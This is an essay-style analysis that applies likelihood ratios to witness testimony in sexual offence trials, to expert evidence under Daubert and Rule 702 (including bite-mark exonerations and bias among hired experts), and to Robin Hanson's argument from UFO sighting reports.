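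A judge can logically reject one account because of another. If two accounts can't both be true and the judge is 99% sure of the first, the second has at most a 1% chance of being true. The danger is becoming sure of the first before weighing the second. Suppose, using invented figures, that the complainant's evidence alone puts the odds of guilt at 24 to 1, or 96%. The defendant, Berg, then testifies without a flaw, as 60% of innocent defendants and 20% of guilty ones could. His testimony divides the odds of guilt by three, to 8 to 1, or 89%. A judge who needs to be 95% sure to convict would therefore convict on the complainant's evidence alone but acquit after weighing both accounts.

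Relying on *W.(D.)* doesn't involve suspicion of complainants. The same steps apply when a shopkeeper says a customer hit him and the customer denies it. Berg's lawyer, Brian Pfefferle, told Mach he welcomed the guidance but thought his client's judge had made exactly the mistake it describes. The court may have been generous to that judge, who had explicitly said he rejected one account because he accepted the other.

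### The case for the defence

Defence lawyers have reasons to worry that don't depend on believing that women lie. A defendant has no duty to explain why anyone would accuse him falsely, and often he can't. If he and the complainant were alone, he may have only his denial and whatever casts doubt on her account. Every rule that keeps such material from the jury therefore most harms defendants who have no other evidence, including innocent ones.

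An honest witness's mistake can do enormous harm. Andrew Malkinson spent 17 years in prison for a rape in Greater Manchester that he didn't commit. The victim had identified him in good faith, and the Court of Appeal cleared him only in 2023, after DNA evidence pointed to another man.

King (2026), in *The uncomfortable truth about rape trials*, argues against the present rules using an imagined case with a teenage defendant. The jury will not hear that the complainant has made three other allegations of rape, all of which the police dropped, or that she had consensual sex in similar circumstances around the same time. Yet if she had never had sex before, King says, the prosecution could tell the jury so. Until 2000, judges had discretion to admit sexual history when a trial would otherwise be unfair.

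King makes a good point about virginity. If sexual history is weak evidence about consent, then a lack of it should not help the prosecution much either. The Law Commission's scheme would partly address this, because judges would consider whether the defence needs the evidence to answer something the prosecution has introduced. The dropped allegations help King's defendant less than they seem to. If police drop 90% of true allegations and 97% of false ones, three dropped cases together make falsehood only about 1.25 times more likely. The fact that the complainant made four allegations might be more informative, but we would need to know how often people who are repeatedly attacked make that many.

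Directions against rape myths raise a different objection, that jurors could take them as an official hint that the complainant is truthful. For decades reformers argued that judges should not tell juries how to regard complainants as a class, yet judges may now have to give a set direction in nearly every sexual offence trial. Scottish Legal News reports that the Criminal Bar Association said it was gravely concerned and argued that judges had been addressing rape myths for decades. Under *Makanjuola*, a judge may warn the jury about a complainant's evidence only if something in the evidence calls for it. The new duty would reverse that default by requiring the direction against myths unless the judge finds it unnecessary.

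How far a direction to jurors departs from an equal standard depends on its wording. Under the old warning, judges told jurors to give a witness less weight, whatever the evidence in the case. Telling jurors that delay alone doesn't show a complaint is false corrects a factual mistake and leaves them to decide the weight. English judges already give defendants similar help. Under *R v Lucas* (1981), they tell jurors that a defendant's lie doesn't in itself prove guilt, because innocent people also lie out of panic or shame. Judges' current guidance on demeanour applies in both directions, treating distress as no more a sign of truth than calmness is of lying.

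A direction would go too far if it told jurors to ignore a delay. Suppose a complainant testifies that she went to the police at the first opportunity, and the defence proves that she spent the previous afternoon with a friend who is a police officer. The delay contradicts her testimony, and the jury should consider it as it would in a theft case. Parliament could reduce the risk of a direction going too far by requiring one only when a myth is likely to affect an issue in the trial, which is how judges use the *Lucas* direction.

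### A high standard and an extra doubt

People arguing about sexual offence trials often confuse a high standard of proof for every defendant with a lower likelihood ratio for complainants' evidence. Both reduce the number of innocent people convicted, so a defence lawyer may see no reason to choose between them.

A high standard of proof and a discount on the complainant's testimony lead to different acquittals. Suppose a woman says that a man raped her and stole her purse. For simplicity, this example assumes that the odds on each charge are even before she testifies and that the jury must be 95% sure to convict. If her evidence has a likelihood ratio of 10, the probability of guilt is 91% on each charge, and the jury should acquit on both. If the ratio is 60, the probability is 98%, and the jury should convict on both. If the jury cuts that ratio from 60 to 15 for the rape charge alone,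 the probability on that charge falls to 94%, and the jury acquits the man of rape while convicting him of theft on the same woman's evidence.

Anyone who thinks that wrongful convictions for rape do exceptional harm can ask for a standard above 95%. But that harm comes from long sentences and lasting disgrace, which wrongful convictions for murder and armed robbery also bring, so the higher standard should apply to those crimes as well. It should cover all evidence, including forensic experts' testimony, whereas the old warning singled out the complainant's testimony.

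The jury might still have a good reason to convict the man of theft and acquit him of rape. If he admits the sex but says she consented, the dispute is about consent, and the purse in his flat proves nothing about that. The jurors would then be responding to different evidence on the two charges, as they would be if the theft charge were the weaker one.

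## Expert evidence in civil and criminal courts

Complainants testify about what happened to them, but expert witnesses can also give opinions, such as that a drug caused a birth defect or that a defendant's teeth left a mark on a body. Jurors seldom know enough science to check these opinions, so American judges first decide whether an expert's method is reliable enough for the jury to hear the testimony. Federal courts use the same rule in civil and criminal cases, but judges have applied it far more strictly to people who sue companies than to prosecutors.

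### What the judge must ask

For most of the twentieth century, many American courts followed *Frye v. United States* (1923), which concerned an early lie detector. Under *Frye*, a judge could admit a new scientific method only if specialists generally accepted it. The U.S. Supreme Court replaced this test for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a suit by two families who blamed the morning-sickness drug Bendectin for their children's birth defects. It told judges to consider several questions about an expert's method:

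- Can people test it, and have they done so?
- Has it gone through peer review and publication?
- What is its known or potential error rate?
- Do any standards control how experts use it?
- Do specialists generally accept it?

Peer review is a weak guarantee, given how little Mahoney's referees agreed with one another. The error rate is more useful because it limits the likelihood ratio. If an examiner wrongly declares a match for one in 20 pairs of samples from different sources, the ratio cannot exceed 20, as with the blood match in the first section. If the examiner never made a mistake, a single match would outweigh all the other evidence in the case.

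Some forensic examiners have treated convictions as proof of their accuracy. *Up to the Courts*, an article in the legal journal *Judicature*, quotes a judge who asked one examiner for his error rate. The examiner said it was zero, because juries had convicted the defendant in every case where he testified. But even if all those verdicts were right, an examiner who declared a match every time would have had the same perfect record, and his testimony would have a likelihood ratio of 1. Measuring an error rate requires testing examiners on samples whose source is known.

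In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), a case about a burst tyre, the Supreme Court held that judges must check the reliability of testimony from engineers and all other experts, not only scientists. Risinger (2000), in *Navigating Expert Reliability*, reads the decision as also requiring judges to examine the particular task, not the general reputation of the field. A handwriting expert might be good at pointing out similarities between two notes but bad at telling whether one person wrote both.

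Since 2000, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence has required that the expert's knowledge help the jury, that the testimony rest on sufficient facts or data, that the methods be reliable, and that the expert have applied them reliably. The rule makes no exception for prosecutors. Anyone who wanted a stricter standard in one kind of court would presumably choose criminal court, since a wrongful conviction does more harm than a mistaken award of damages.

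### Risinger's survey

Michael Risinger, a law professor at Seton Hall University, suspected the opposite was happening. He searched a legal database for American court opinions that cited *Daubert* between July 1993 and August 1999, and found nearly 1,600. He read all the criminal cases, and his research assistant read a sample of half the federal civil cases. They counted how often one side succeeded in keeping out the other side's expert.

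| Whose expert was challenged | Federal appeals courts | Federal trial courts | State courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecution's | 6 of 67 | 1 of 12, in part | 50 of 211 |
| Criminal defendant's | 44 of 54 | 28 of 42 | about three-quarters of 70 |
| Civil plaintiff's | nearly two-thirds | nearly two-thirds | 40% |
| Civil defendant's | slightly over half | under half | about 40% |

The figures for criminal appeals look worse than they are. Prosecutors cannot appeal against an acquittal, so nearly all these appeals concerned prosecution experts whom trial judges had admitted or defence experts whom they had excluded. Appeals courts overturn such decisions only for an abuse of discretion. If they upheld most decisions, whichever side had won, they would still mostly allow prosecution experts and exclude defence experts, much as the figures show.

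The trial courts' figures are better evidence, although they include only 12 challenges to prosecution experts. Only one challenge succeeded, and only in part. The judge let a handwriting expert point out similarities but not say who had written the document. If each challenge had had the same two-thirds chance of success as companies' challenges to plaintiffs' experts, the chance of one success or none would have been about 1 in 21,000. Judges don't publish every ruling, but Risinger thought that a judge who excluded a prosecution expert entirely would almost certainly have written an opinion about it.

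Prosecutors lost more often in state courts, where defendants challenged DNA evidence, a roadside eye-movement test for drunkenness and psychological testimony about victims of child abuse. Risinger warned that the totals don't prove a double standard, because criminal and civil cases usually involve different kinds of expertise. Prosecutors' experts may also have been better.

Dioso-Villa (2016), in *Is the Expert Admissibility Game Fixed?*, tested this possibility by looking only at fire investigators, who testify in both arson trials and civil suits, such as those over insurance. She examined 57 federal and state opinions and adjusted for the expert's qualifications, the lawyers' experience, the judge's politics and the rules of evidence. The side that offered the expert still had a large effect on whether the judge admitted the testimony, though the effect was smaller on appeal. The sample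 is small for so many adjustments, but the result makes it harder to attribute the whole gap to differences between fields.

*The Myth of the Reliability Test* (Garrett and Fabricant, 2018) collected 229 state criminal cases in which courts discussed the reliability requirement. The courts always admitted the evidence, mostly by citing earlier decisions or the expert's qualifications.

But civil courts are stricter with some experts than with others. ProMarket's *Expert Economist Testimonies Are Challenged More Often in Antitrust Cases* (2025) counts 286 challenges to economists between 1993 and 2021, and judges excluded all or part of the testimony in only 36% of them. Risinger's figure of nearly two-thirds for civil plaintiffs' experts therefore shouldn't be generalized to all civil litigation.

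### Bite marks

Prosecutors used bite marks for decades to identify murderers and rapists. A dentist compared a mark on the victim's skin with a mould of the suspect's teeth and said whether they matched. In 2009 the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, reported that no forensic method except DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to consistently connect a sample to one particular person. Nobody had established that people's teeth are distinctive enough, or that skin records their pattern accurately enough, for a bite mark to identify someone.

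In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology examined several methods of matching samples. It wanted studies in which examiners judged samples of known origin, so that courts could learn how often examiners were wrong. Bite-mark analysis fell far short of this standard. In one study, certified examiners looked at photographs of 100 injuries and agreed unanimously in only four cases on whether there was enough evidence to tell if the injury was a human bite. The council thought the method had little prospect of becoming valid and advised against spending much money on trying to validate it.

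In 1998 a Louisiana jury convicted Jimmie Duncan of murdering his girlfriend's 23-month-old daughter, who had drowned in 1993 while he was looking after her, and sent him to death row. The jury convicted him partly because a dentist, Michael West, had matched marks on her body to Duncan's teeth. Webster (2025), in *He Was Convicted Based on Allegedly Fabricated Bite Mark Analysis*, describes a recording of West pressing a mould of Duncan's teeth into the child's body. Doing so could produce a match whether or not Duncan had bitten her, and such a match has a likelihood ratio of 1. West has since said he no longer thinks bite-mark analysis is reliable enough for court.

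In June 2026 the Louisiana Supreme Court upheld a ruling that threw out Jimmie Duncan's conviction. Webster (2026) reports in *Louisiana Supreme Court Frees Death Row Prisoner* that one justice called the bite-mark evidence "scientifically indefensible". Duncan had spent 27 years on death row, and was the tenth prisoner freed after a conviction that relied partly on West or the pathologist who worked with him. Kissinger (2026) writes in *Jimmie Duncan Deserves His Life Back* that prosecutors could still try him again.

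Other courts are reconsidering old cases. *A 1989 Eugene murder conviction relied on junk science* (Wilson, 2026) reports the release of Robert Lyons in Oregon. *Prosecutors Want to Keep a Man in Prison for His Wife's Murder* (Segura and Smith, 2026) reports that a judge has thrown out Charles McCrory's 1985 conviction because of its bite-mark evidence, but that prosecutors are resisting his release.

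The two scientific reports had less effect on what juries hear in new trials. Daniel Capra, the law professor who assists the committee responsible for the federal evidence rules, writes in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024) that most courts have generally followed precedent despite the reports. Firearms evidence is a partial exception. *Judging Firearms Evidence and the Rule 702 Amendments* (Garrett, Scurich and colleagues, 2023) describes a dramatic rise in judges' attention to the scientific limits of this evidence, and a longer study, *Judging Firearms Evidence* (2024), finds judges increasingly sceptical of it. But judges tend to restrict what firearms examiners may say rather than exclude their testimony.

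### Experts and the side that hires them

Judges could trust prosecutors' experts more if they were less partisan than other parties' experts. It is hard to tell in court whether payment influences experts, because lawyers look for experts who already favour their side. In *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, Neal (2016) surveyed 206 forensic psychologists and found that those more strongly opposed to the death penalty were more willing to work for the defence in capital cases.

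Murrie and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, avoided this problem by assigning experts to a side at random. They offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two standard measures of how dangerous an offender is. About three weeks later, 108 came back to score files for what they thought was a real legal case. A lawyer met each expert for about 15 minutes and claimed to represent either the prosecution or the defence. Everyone then scored the same three main files, and only four guessed that the case was a deception.

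Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that experts who thought they were working for the prosecution scored the same offenders about three points higher on average on the Psychopathy Checklist than those who thought they were working for the defense. The checklist is a 40-point scale on which scores of 30 or more usually count as high. When the researchers compared every possible pair of opposing experts, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher in 29% of pairs. Ordinary measurement error should produce a gap that large less than 3% of the time. The gap was smaller on the other measure, the Static-99, which leaves less to the expert's judgment.

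When the researchers told participants the results, people in public jobs suspected private practitioners of this bias, older experts suspected younger ones, and newcomers suspected experienced ones. The experiment had no group working for a neutral court, so it can't show which side's scores were further from the truth.

Later results are less clear-cut. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) gave 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany a summary of a child abuse case. Participants assigned to the defence emphasised evidence against the child's statement more than those assigned to the prosecution, but the groups did not differ significantly in how credible they rated the statement. Comparing rival explanations in a structured table did not reduce the bias. Otzipka and Volbert also describe an earlier experiment in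 which letters from opposing sides produced no allegiance to either side.

Experts probably lean towards whoever hires them, by an amount that depends on the task. The bias affects experts on both sides, so it is no reason to favour the prosecution's. It does more damage when only one side can afford an expert, because jurors then have no opposing score to make them suspicious.

### Innocent explanations of the gap

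Prosecutors offer some excellent evidence, such as DNA from a single person, and some defendants offer poor evidence. Several appeals in Risinger's survey concerned lie-detector results, which judges have good reason to distrust. But differences in the quality of evidence can't explain why judges admitted bite-mark evidence, or why Dioso-Villa found a gap among fire experts.

Criminal defence lawyers may also bring weaker challenges. A company facing thousands of lawsuits can pay specialists to look for flaws in a study, while a public defender may have only a few hours to do it. In the trials of people whom DNA evidence later cleared, defence lawyers rarely questioned invalid forensic testimony or obtained their own experts. A judge who hears no good objection has less reason to exclude an expert. But the rule requires the side offering the expert to show that the testimony is reliable,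 so once the defence has objected, a prosecutor shouldn't win merely because the objection was poor.

Some lawyers may leave expert evidence unchallenged because they expect to lose. *Daubert Strategies for the Criminal Defense Bar* advises them that a challenge can have other benefits even when they are nearly certain how the judge will rule. If many lawyers give up, judges see few serious challenges and may conclude that there is little wrong with the evidence. Pringle made a similar mistake about falling stones when he treated the lack of good reports as evidence that none had fallen.

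Defendants' lack of money helps to explain why prosecution experts survive challenges, but it explains less fully why federal trial judges excluded two-thirds of the defence experts whom prosecutors challenged. Poor defendants may hire cheaper and worse experts. Dioso-Villa's adjustment for qualifications suggests that this is not the full explanation, though qualifications are only a rough guide to the quality of an expert's work.

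Long precedent probably explains much of the difference between civil and criminal courts. In 2013 a federal judge in Puerto Rico let a firearms expert claim to be 100% certain of a match, saying that the court would remain "faithful to the long-standing tradition" of admitting such testimony. Following precedent makes the law predictable, but later decisions that rely on the first one add no evidence that the method works. Civil plaintiffs, by contrast, often bring new claims about new products, with no line of favourable decisions behind them.

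Precedent therefore explains the gap better than it justifies it. Judges may also assume that most defendants are guilty, and that the prosecution's expert is therefore probably right. Even if that is true, it has no bearing on whether the expert's method works. A judge who admits a poor method because the defendant is probably guilty lets the jury count the other evidence against him twice, once directly and again as what appears to be scientific evidence.

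### The 2023 amendment

The latest change to Rule 702 began in 2016, when Eric Lander, who was helping to lead the review by the president's council, telephoned Capra to ask whether the rules committee could set standards for forensic evidence. Capra drafted a separate rule that would have required studies showing that a forensic method was accurate and that the examiner could apply it. The committee rejected the rule, partly because members asked why they should single out forensic science when judges also admitted doubtful experts of other kinds.

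This was a fair objection to the form of Capra's rule but not to its content. Anyone who claims that two samples match should be able to say how often such claims are wrong, whether the case is a murder or a dispute over a forged cheque. The committee also considered forbidding all experts from overstating their conclusions. Capra had found that forensic experts did this in about a quarter of reported federal criminal cases. The Department of Justice, which employs federal prosecutors, opposed the ban and said its own guidelines would deal with the problem.

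The compromise amendment that took effect on 1 December 2023 explicitly requires the side offering an expert to show that the testimony "more likely than not" meets the rule's requirements. Many judges had been leaving serious flaws in expert testimony for the jury to consider. JD Supra's *The New Daubert Standard* cites a review of more than 1,000 federal trial court opinions from 2020, which found that 65% did not mention the "more likely than not" standard. The amended rule also requires the expert's opinion to reflect a reliable application of the method. Under an official note, forensic experts should avoid claiming complete certainty if their method is subjective, and judges should obtain an error rate where possible.

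In civil cases, several federal appeals courts have since become stricter. Faegre Drinker's *Clearing the Weeds* (2025) describes a Ninth Circuit ruling, in a case about the weedkiller Roundup, that judges may not presume expert testimony admissible. Mickus, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Amended Rule 702 in 2025–26*, say that ten of the thirteen federal circuits now arguably apply the amendment as the committee intended. Both reviews come from civil defence lawyers, whose clients benefit when judges exclude plaintiffs' experts. Plaintiffs' lawyers are less convinced, and Debrosse and Patterson (2025), in *Unpacking Rule Changes on Expert Testimony*, found the position still "murky" after 18 months.

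A 2026 case shows that the amendment doesn't always favour companies. Families claimed that taking the painkiller Tylenol during pregnancy had caused autism and attention-deficit disorder in their children, and a trial judge excluded their experts. In July the Second Circuit ruled that the exclusion was wrong, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Says Tylenol Maker Must Face Autism, ADHD Suits*. Lowenstein Sandler's *Rutledge v. Walgreen* says the court reasoned that judges should keep out testimony beyond the bounds of legitimate scientific debate but should not decide which side of that debate is more persuasive. The court refused in October to reconsider. Also in July, however, the Eleventh Circuit upheld the exclusion of plaintiffs' experts in toxic-waste suits against Lockheed Martin.

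Criminal cases show less sign of change. In *US v. Graham* (2024), a federal judge admitted a firearms examiner's testimony but, because of the amendment, required her to follow the Department of Justice's guidelines on wording. Those guidelines forbid claims of a zero error rate but let an examiner report a "source identification". Capra says officials explained to him at four meetings how this differs from a "match", and he never understood the difference. If he couldn't understand it, jurors are unlikely to give the testimony less weight because of the wording.

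The amendment also doesn't bind state courts, which handle most American criminal cases, including those of Duncan, Lyons and McCrory. Some states choose to copy changes to the federal rules. If federal judges exclude more civil plaintiffs' experts while only limiting what prosecutors' experts may say, the gap that Risinger found will widen.

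## Witness reports of unidentified objects in the sky

In June 2021 the economist Robin Hanson used criminal trials to argue that people dismiss reports of alien spacecraft too quickly. The chance that one randomly chosen person will try to kill another during a particular hour is less than one in a million million, but courts take such accusations seriously and accept personal testimony as evidence. Hanson put the prior probability that aliens are behind the hardest-to-explain sightings of unidentified flying objects (UFOs) at one in 10,000 or more, which is at least 100 million times higher. He concluded that the kinds and amounts of evidence used to convict people of crimes should also be enough to decide whether some UFOs are alien.

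Hanson was answering people who rule out aliens without looking at any reports, which his prior of one in 10,000 would not justify. But that prior is only one of the eight numbers he said a full analysis needs: a prior and a likelihood for each of four explanations (error, hoaxes, secret organisations on Earth, and aliens).

### Why the murder figure is so small

The murder figure is tiny because it describes one fully specified event, with a particular attacker, victim and hour. A false accusation of exactly that event is rare for the same reason, like a false report of one particular number in Price's lottery. Suppose a town of 100,000 people has ten attempted murders a year. There are about 10 billion ways to pair an attacker with a victim, and 8,760 hours in a year, so the prior probability of any one combination is about one in 9 trillion. Suppose also that witnesses report five of the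 ten attempts and make one false accusation a year. Five of the six accusations are then true, so someone who hears one and knows nothing else should think it 83% likely to be true. The number of combinations doesn't affect this result because it lowers the probabilities of the true event and the false accusation by the same factor.

Hanson's alien figure is about whether aliens visit at all, not whether a particular sighting report is true. The matching question about murder is whether anyone ever attempts it, and people do. To compare the two fairly, we need to know what share of dramatic UFO reports are true. Suppose there is one chance in 10,000 that aliens visit, and that half of the dramatic reports are true if they do. Such a report then has one chance in 20,000 of being true before anyone examines its details, compared with 83% for the accusation.

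Courts also usually start from a known harm and a short list of explanations. Suppose a man has a knife wound in his back and only 20 people could have stabbed him, so each has a prior probability of 5%. The table compares one of these suspects with Hanson's aliens, assuming each independent witness's report has a likelihood ratio of 20.

| Independent witnesses | Probability that the suspect did it | Probability that aliens visit |
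|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 95% | 4% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 44% |
| 4 | more than 99.9% | 94% |

Two witnesses might be enough to convict the suspect, but alien visits would still be very unlikely after two witnesses reported them. Two more witnesses would make visits very likely, so Hanson's prior doesn't rule out believing in them if witnesses this good exist. It is harder to establish whether any sighting really is 20 times as probable if aliens visit as if they don't.

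### Four factors of one tenth

Hanson reached one in 10,000 by multiplying four estimates, each of which assumes that the earlier ones hold:

1. Life began elsewhere, and rocks carried it to the cluster of young stars in which the sun formed.
2. Another star in that cluster produced a long-lived advanced civilisation long ago.
3. That civilisation kept itself from spreading, and travelled here to keep others from spreading too.
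4. While it waits, it causes or allows the kind of glimpses that UFO witnesses describe.

He thought each factor had a probability of at least 10%. The result is very sensitive to that figure. If each factor is 3%, the product is less than one in a million, and if each is 1%, it is one in 100 million. Nobody has measured how often rocks carry life between stars. The third factor also combines several conditions, since the civilisation must have made the journey, restrain all its own members and want to restrain everyone else.

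The fourth factor drew many objections. Hanson answered that human societies also do things that seem to defeat their own purposes, so we shouldn't be confident about what aliens would do. *Point by point reply to Yudkowsky on UFOs* similarly argues that aliens might have reasons to let people see them sometimes. These defences show that the behaviour is possible, but not that it has a 10% chance. One reader of Hanson's blog responded that if we know nothing about the aliens' goals, any particular behaviour should get a low probability, because they could have behaved in so many other ways. Also, if 10% seems reasonable only because people report such glimpses, the reports have already raised the prior, and using them again as evidence would count them twice.

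### Thorstad's criticism

In *My Awkward Inference*, Hanson also tries to rule out the ordinary explanations. He writes that people have reported more than 100,000 sightings since 1940. He considers about 5% of them "strong", because they have many witnesses, reliable witnesses or physical evidence, and says at least 1,000 of these describe abilities far beyond any known aircraft. He thinks error could explain only a modest share of those 1,000. In his view, hoaxes would require an enormous conspiracy, and an American one could hardly have reached the Soviet Union, where people reported similar things. He concludes that the remaining explanations are secret groups on Earth or beyond it.

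The philosopher David Thorstad objected in *Epistemics* (2023) that Hanson had dismissed error as an explanation without an argument, only suggesting that readers who disagreed should "pay more attention". Error is the usual explanation for sightings of ghosts, witches and Bigfoot, and Thorstad asked why UFOs should be different. Hanson wrote that the best evidence for angels, ghosts and fairies looked "much worse to me". Thorstad appeals to the maxim about extraordinary claims, but his criticism doesn't need it, because anyone who believes one group of witnesses and rejects another should be able to say what the difference is.

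Hanson (2021) gives a fuller answer in an earlier post, *UFOs Show Govt. Competence As Either Surprisingly High Or Low*. He says that in the hardest cases, several sober people describe the same solid-looking object, seen in good conditions and moving as no known aircraft could. He doesn't think honest, sane people make mistakes that large. He adds that our best theories predict aliens but not spirits, which is a fair reason to give aliens a higher prior than ghosts. It is a weaker reason to rank aliens above Bigfoot, which neither post discusses, because an undiscovered ape would not have had to cross interstellar space.

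Hanson may be right that the evidence for UFOs is better than the evidence for ghosts, but readers can't check his impression. A blinded evaluation could test it. Someone would remove from the files every word that reveals what the witnesses thought they saw, then ask judges to rate the lighting, the distance, the number of independent witnesses and the delay before anyone wrote the story down.

Even with Hanson's prior, error is hard to rule out. Suppose a reader starts out 90% sure that error explains the hardest cases and gives aliens one chance in 10,000. Aliens become the likelier explanation only if those cases are more than 9,000 times as probable under alien visits as under witness error. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how often honest people make extreme mistakes.

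### The Zond IV witnesses

On the evening of 3 March 1968, a Soviet spacecraft, Zond IV, broke up in the atmosphere over the eastern United States. Hundreds of people between Kentucky and Pennsylvania saw a silent procession of glowing fragments with golden-orange tails. The US Air Force collected 78 reports, about 30 of them detailed. Hartmann compared the reports with what had happened in *Processes of Perception, Conception, and Reporting*, a chapter of a University of Colorado study of UFOs.

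| What witnesses said | Number of reports | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| There was no sound | 20 | Correct |
| It moved straight and steadily | 12 | Correct |
| It might be a meteor or a re-entry | 12 | Correct or close |
| The lights flew in "formation" | 17 | Misleading |
| It was less than 20 miles away | 13 | Wrong |
| It had the shape of a cigar, rocket or saucer | 7 | Wrong |
| It changed direction | 6 | Wrong |
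| It had windows | 3 | Wrong |

The most mistaken reports were very detailed. One witness described square windows lit from inside and a body made of flat sheets that looked riveted together. Another signalled to the lights in Morse code with a flashlight, then felt an overpowering urge to sleep while her dog whimpered between two bins. If nobody had known about the spacecraft, these would have been impressive UFO reports.

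Hartmann thought that all the reports together would have suggested a re-entry to anyone familiar with one. But only about a quarter of them clearly indicated one, another quarter were misleading, and the rest contained too little information. Witnesses who recognised a re-entry wrote briefly, and some reported it only when asked. The most excited witnesses wrote the longest accounts, and these were the least accurate, so an investigator who favoured detailed testimony would have chosen the worst reports.

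The folklorist Thomas Bullard defends the witnesses in *Calibrating the Instrument*, emphasising that most described the lights, the silence and the direction of movement faithfully, and that wild inventions were rare. He concludes that people are good at reporting what is visible but bad at judging size, height and speed. This seems a fair reading of the Zond IV reports, but it weakens Hanson's case, which relies heavily on impossible speeds and accelerations. Suppose a light moves through 60 degrees of sky in ten seconds at a constant distance from the witness. If it is ten miles away, it is travelling at about 3,800 miles an hour. If it is 100 yards away, its speed is about 20 miles an hour, and it could be a bird. A witness who misjudges the distance can report everything else correctly and still describe an impossible craft. Radar can measure the distance if it has picked up the same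 object.

Hanson's hardest cases have several witnesses who agree, but witnesses can agree on a mistake. On 13 March 1997, thousands of people in Arizona saw lights in a V shape pass over Phoenix. Bullard considers the evidence overwhelming that the lights were five military aircraft at about 6,100 metres. He collected 128 published accounts, and 37% of them described a solid structure carrying the lights. One man thought it had passed 30 metres above him. Bullard explains that bright lights make the sky between them look darker, and the eye joins the lights into one object. Witnesses miles apart can have the same illusion without speaking to one another. Their agreement is good evidence of lights in a V, but much weaker evidence of a craft.

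### Choosing from 100,000 reports

Hanson's 1,000 strong, dramatic cases are about 1% of all UFO reports. At least three of the 78 reports of the Zond IV re-entry, or about 4%, described windows on the object. If 4% of all UFO reports contained such extreme mistakes, 100,000 reports would include about 4,000 of them. Most would lack the extra witnesses or physical evidence that Hanson requires, and a fiery re-entry may cause more mistakes than a distant aeroplane. But one person who reported windows on Zond IV said that everyone present had seen them.

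*Littlewood's Law and the Global Media* makes the general point that rare errors and hoaxes are sure to happen in a large enough population, and that the media pick them out. A case that would be astonishing in a random sample of ten reports may be unsurprising as the best of 100,000. Strong cases are evidence for aliens only if there are more of them than mistakes and hoaxes would produce, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how many those would produce.

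Bullard tried to improve the sample by choosing 697 unexplained reports from experienced observers, such as military personnel, civilian pilots, scientists and forest fire lookouts. In 44% of them, the object probably or certainly left at tremendous speed. The unexplained reports mentioned manoeuvres more often than 102 reports from similar observers about objects that investigators had identified. He argues that unrelated mistakes should not show such consistent features.

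Sorting reports by whether anyone has explained them could produce this pattern by itself. Suppose 10,000 people report objects that are all ordinary, and 1,000 of them mistakenly describe a sudden manoeuvre. Investigators identify 95% of the objects reported without a manoeuvre but only half of those reported with one, because the false detail misleads them. Of the 950 reports left unexplained, 500, or 53%, describe a manoeuvre, compared with about 6% of the explained ones. To rule this out, Bullard would need to know how often equally experienced observers describe manoeuvres that didn't happen.

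Hartmann also considered the missing evidence. He used bright fireballs to estimate how many people must have a spectacle in their sky before someone reports it. He calculated that if even 2% of UFO reports described extraordinary craft, every American must have had one above the horizon for about 40 seconds at some time in 20 years, without anyone recording it conclusively. The estimate is rough, since his three methods gave results that differed by a factor of 100. John Pringle reasoned similarly about meteorites and was wrong, partly because ridicule kept witnesses quiet. But ridicule doesn't affect automatic cameras, which had recorded fireballs. Hartmann concluded that between 0% and 2% of reports could involve something extraordinary, and that 0% was a defensible answer.

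### How a court would treat a sighting

Michael Bohlander, a law professor at Durham University and former German judge, examined how courts would treat testimony about UFOs and alien encounters. For *Alien Encounter Narratives in a Forensic Environment* (2024), he searched legal databases and found 64 ordinary American cases from 1977 to 2022 in which UFOs or aliens came up. None depended on whether an encounter had happened, so he wrote hypothetical cases that did.

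In one of Bohlander's examples, a driver swerves into another car and says a large disc had flown low over him. If nobody else saw it, Bohlander expects a German civil judge to be unconvinced and find the driver liable. If three unconnected witnesses also saw the disc and one photographed it, he thinks the judge would find it very hard to reject the story merely because it involved a UFO. If the injured driver agrees that the disc was there, the court must normally accept it as a fact without hearing evidence.

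These outcomes are weaker evidence about aliens than they seem. If both drivers in a lawsuit agree that they saw a disc, the court treats it as fact for that case, but they might both be wrong. In a criminal trial, a judge who thought the driver's story only 10% likely might still have to acquit him, because the standard of proof protects the accused. Bohlander notes that finding there was a UFO is not the same as finding there was an alien craft. The court needs to decide only whether something startled the driver, which could have been a flock of birds or a strange balloon.

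Like Hanson, Bohlander points out that one witness's word can send a defendant to prison for life. He regards the demand for extraordinary evidence as a prejudice that lets scientists ignore testimony altogether. He imagines Amy, a ten-year-old in an Amish village who has never seen a picture of an alien. She runs home and describes three small grey people and a silver sphere, and other children independently tell similar stories. Bohlander asks what reason we would have to reject their evidence, apart from a refusal to believe that such things happen.

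If all this had really happened, it would be strong evidence, and refusing to consider it would be unreasonable. But Bohlander assumes that the usual sources of error are absent. In a real case, an investigator would have to establish that the children hadn't seen such pictures or talked to one another. Kluger (2026), in *America Is Finally Taking Extraterrestrials Seriously*, describes two brothers in Minnesota, aged 10 and 8, who said in August 1948 that a grey disc two feet wide had landed between them, whistled and flown away. They too ran straight to their parents. But the boys were together, and flying saucers had been in the news for a year.

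Bohlander's tests of a good witness include spontaneity, detail and consistency. They help show whether a person is sincere and remembers the experience well. Many of the Phoenix witnesses who saw a solid craft would probably have passed them.

### Official findings and testimony to Congress

Recent testimony in Washington has focused more on what officials know than on sightings. Some witnesses say that the US government has recovered alien craft and is hiding them. The Pentagon's All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office (AARO) examined such claims in a history of official investigations. In *Written Testimony* to a House committee, Shellenberger (2024) reports that the office found the claims inaccurate and blamed "circular reporting" among a group of believers. If that is right, a dozen officials who heard the story from one another provide little more evidence than one official would. But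 Shellenberger also reports that critics found that the history contained many factual errors and cited sources as poor as Wikipedia.

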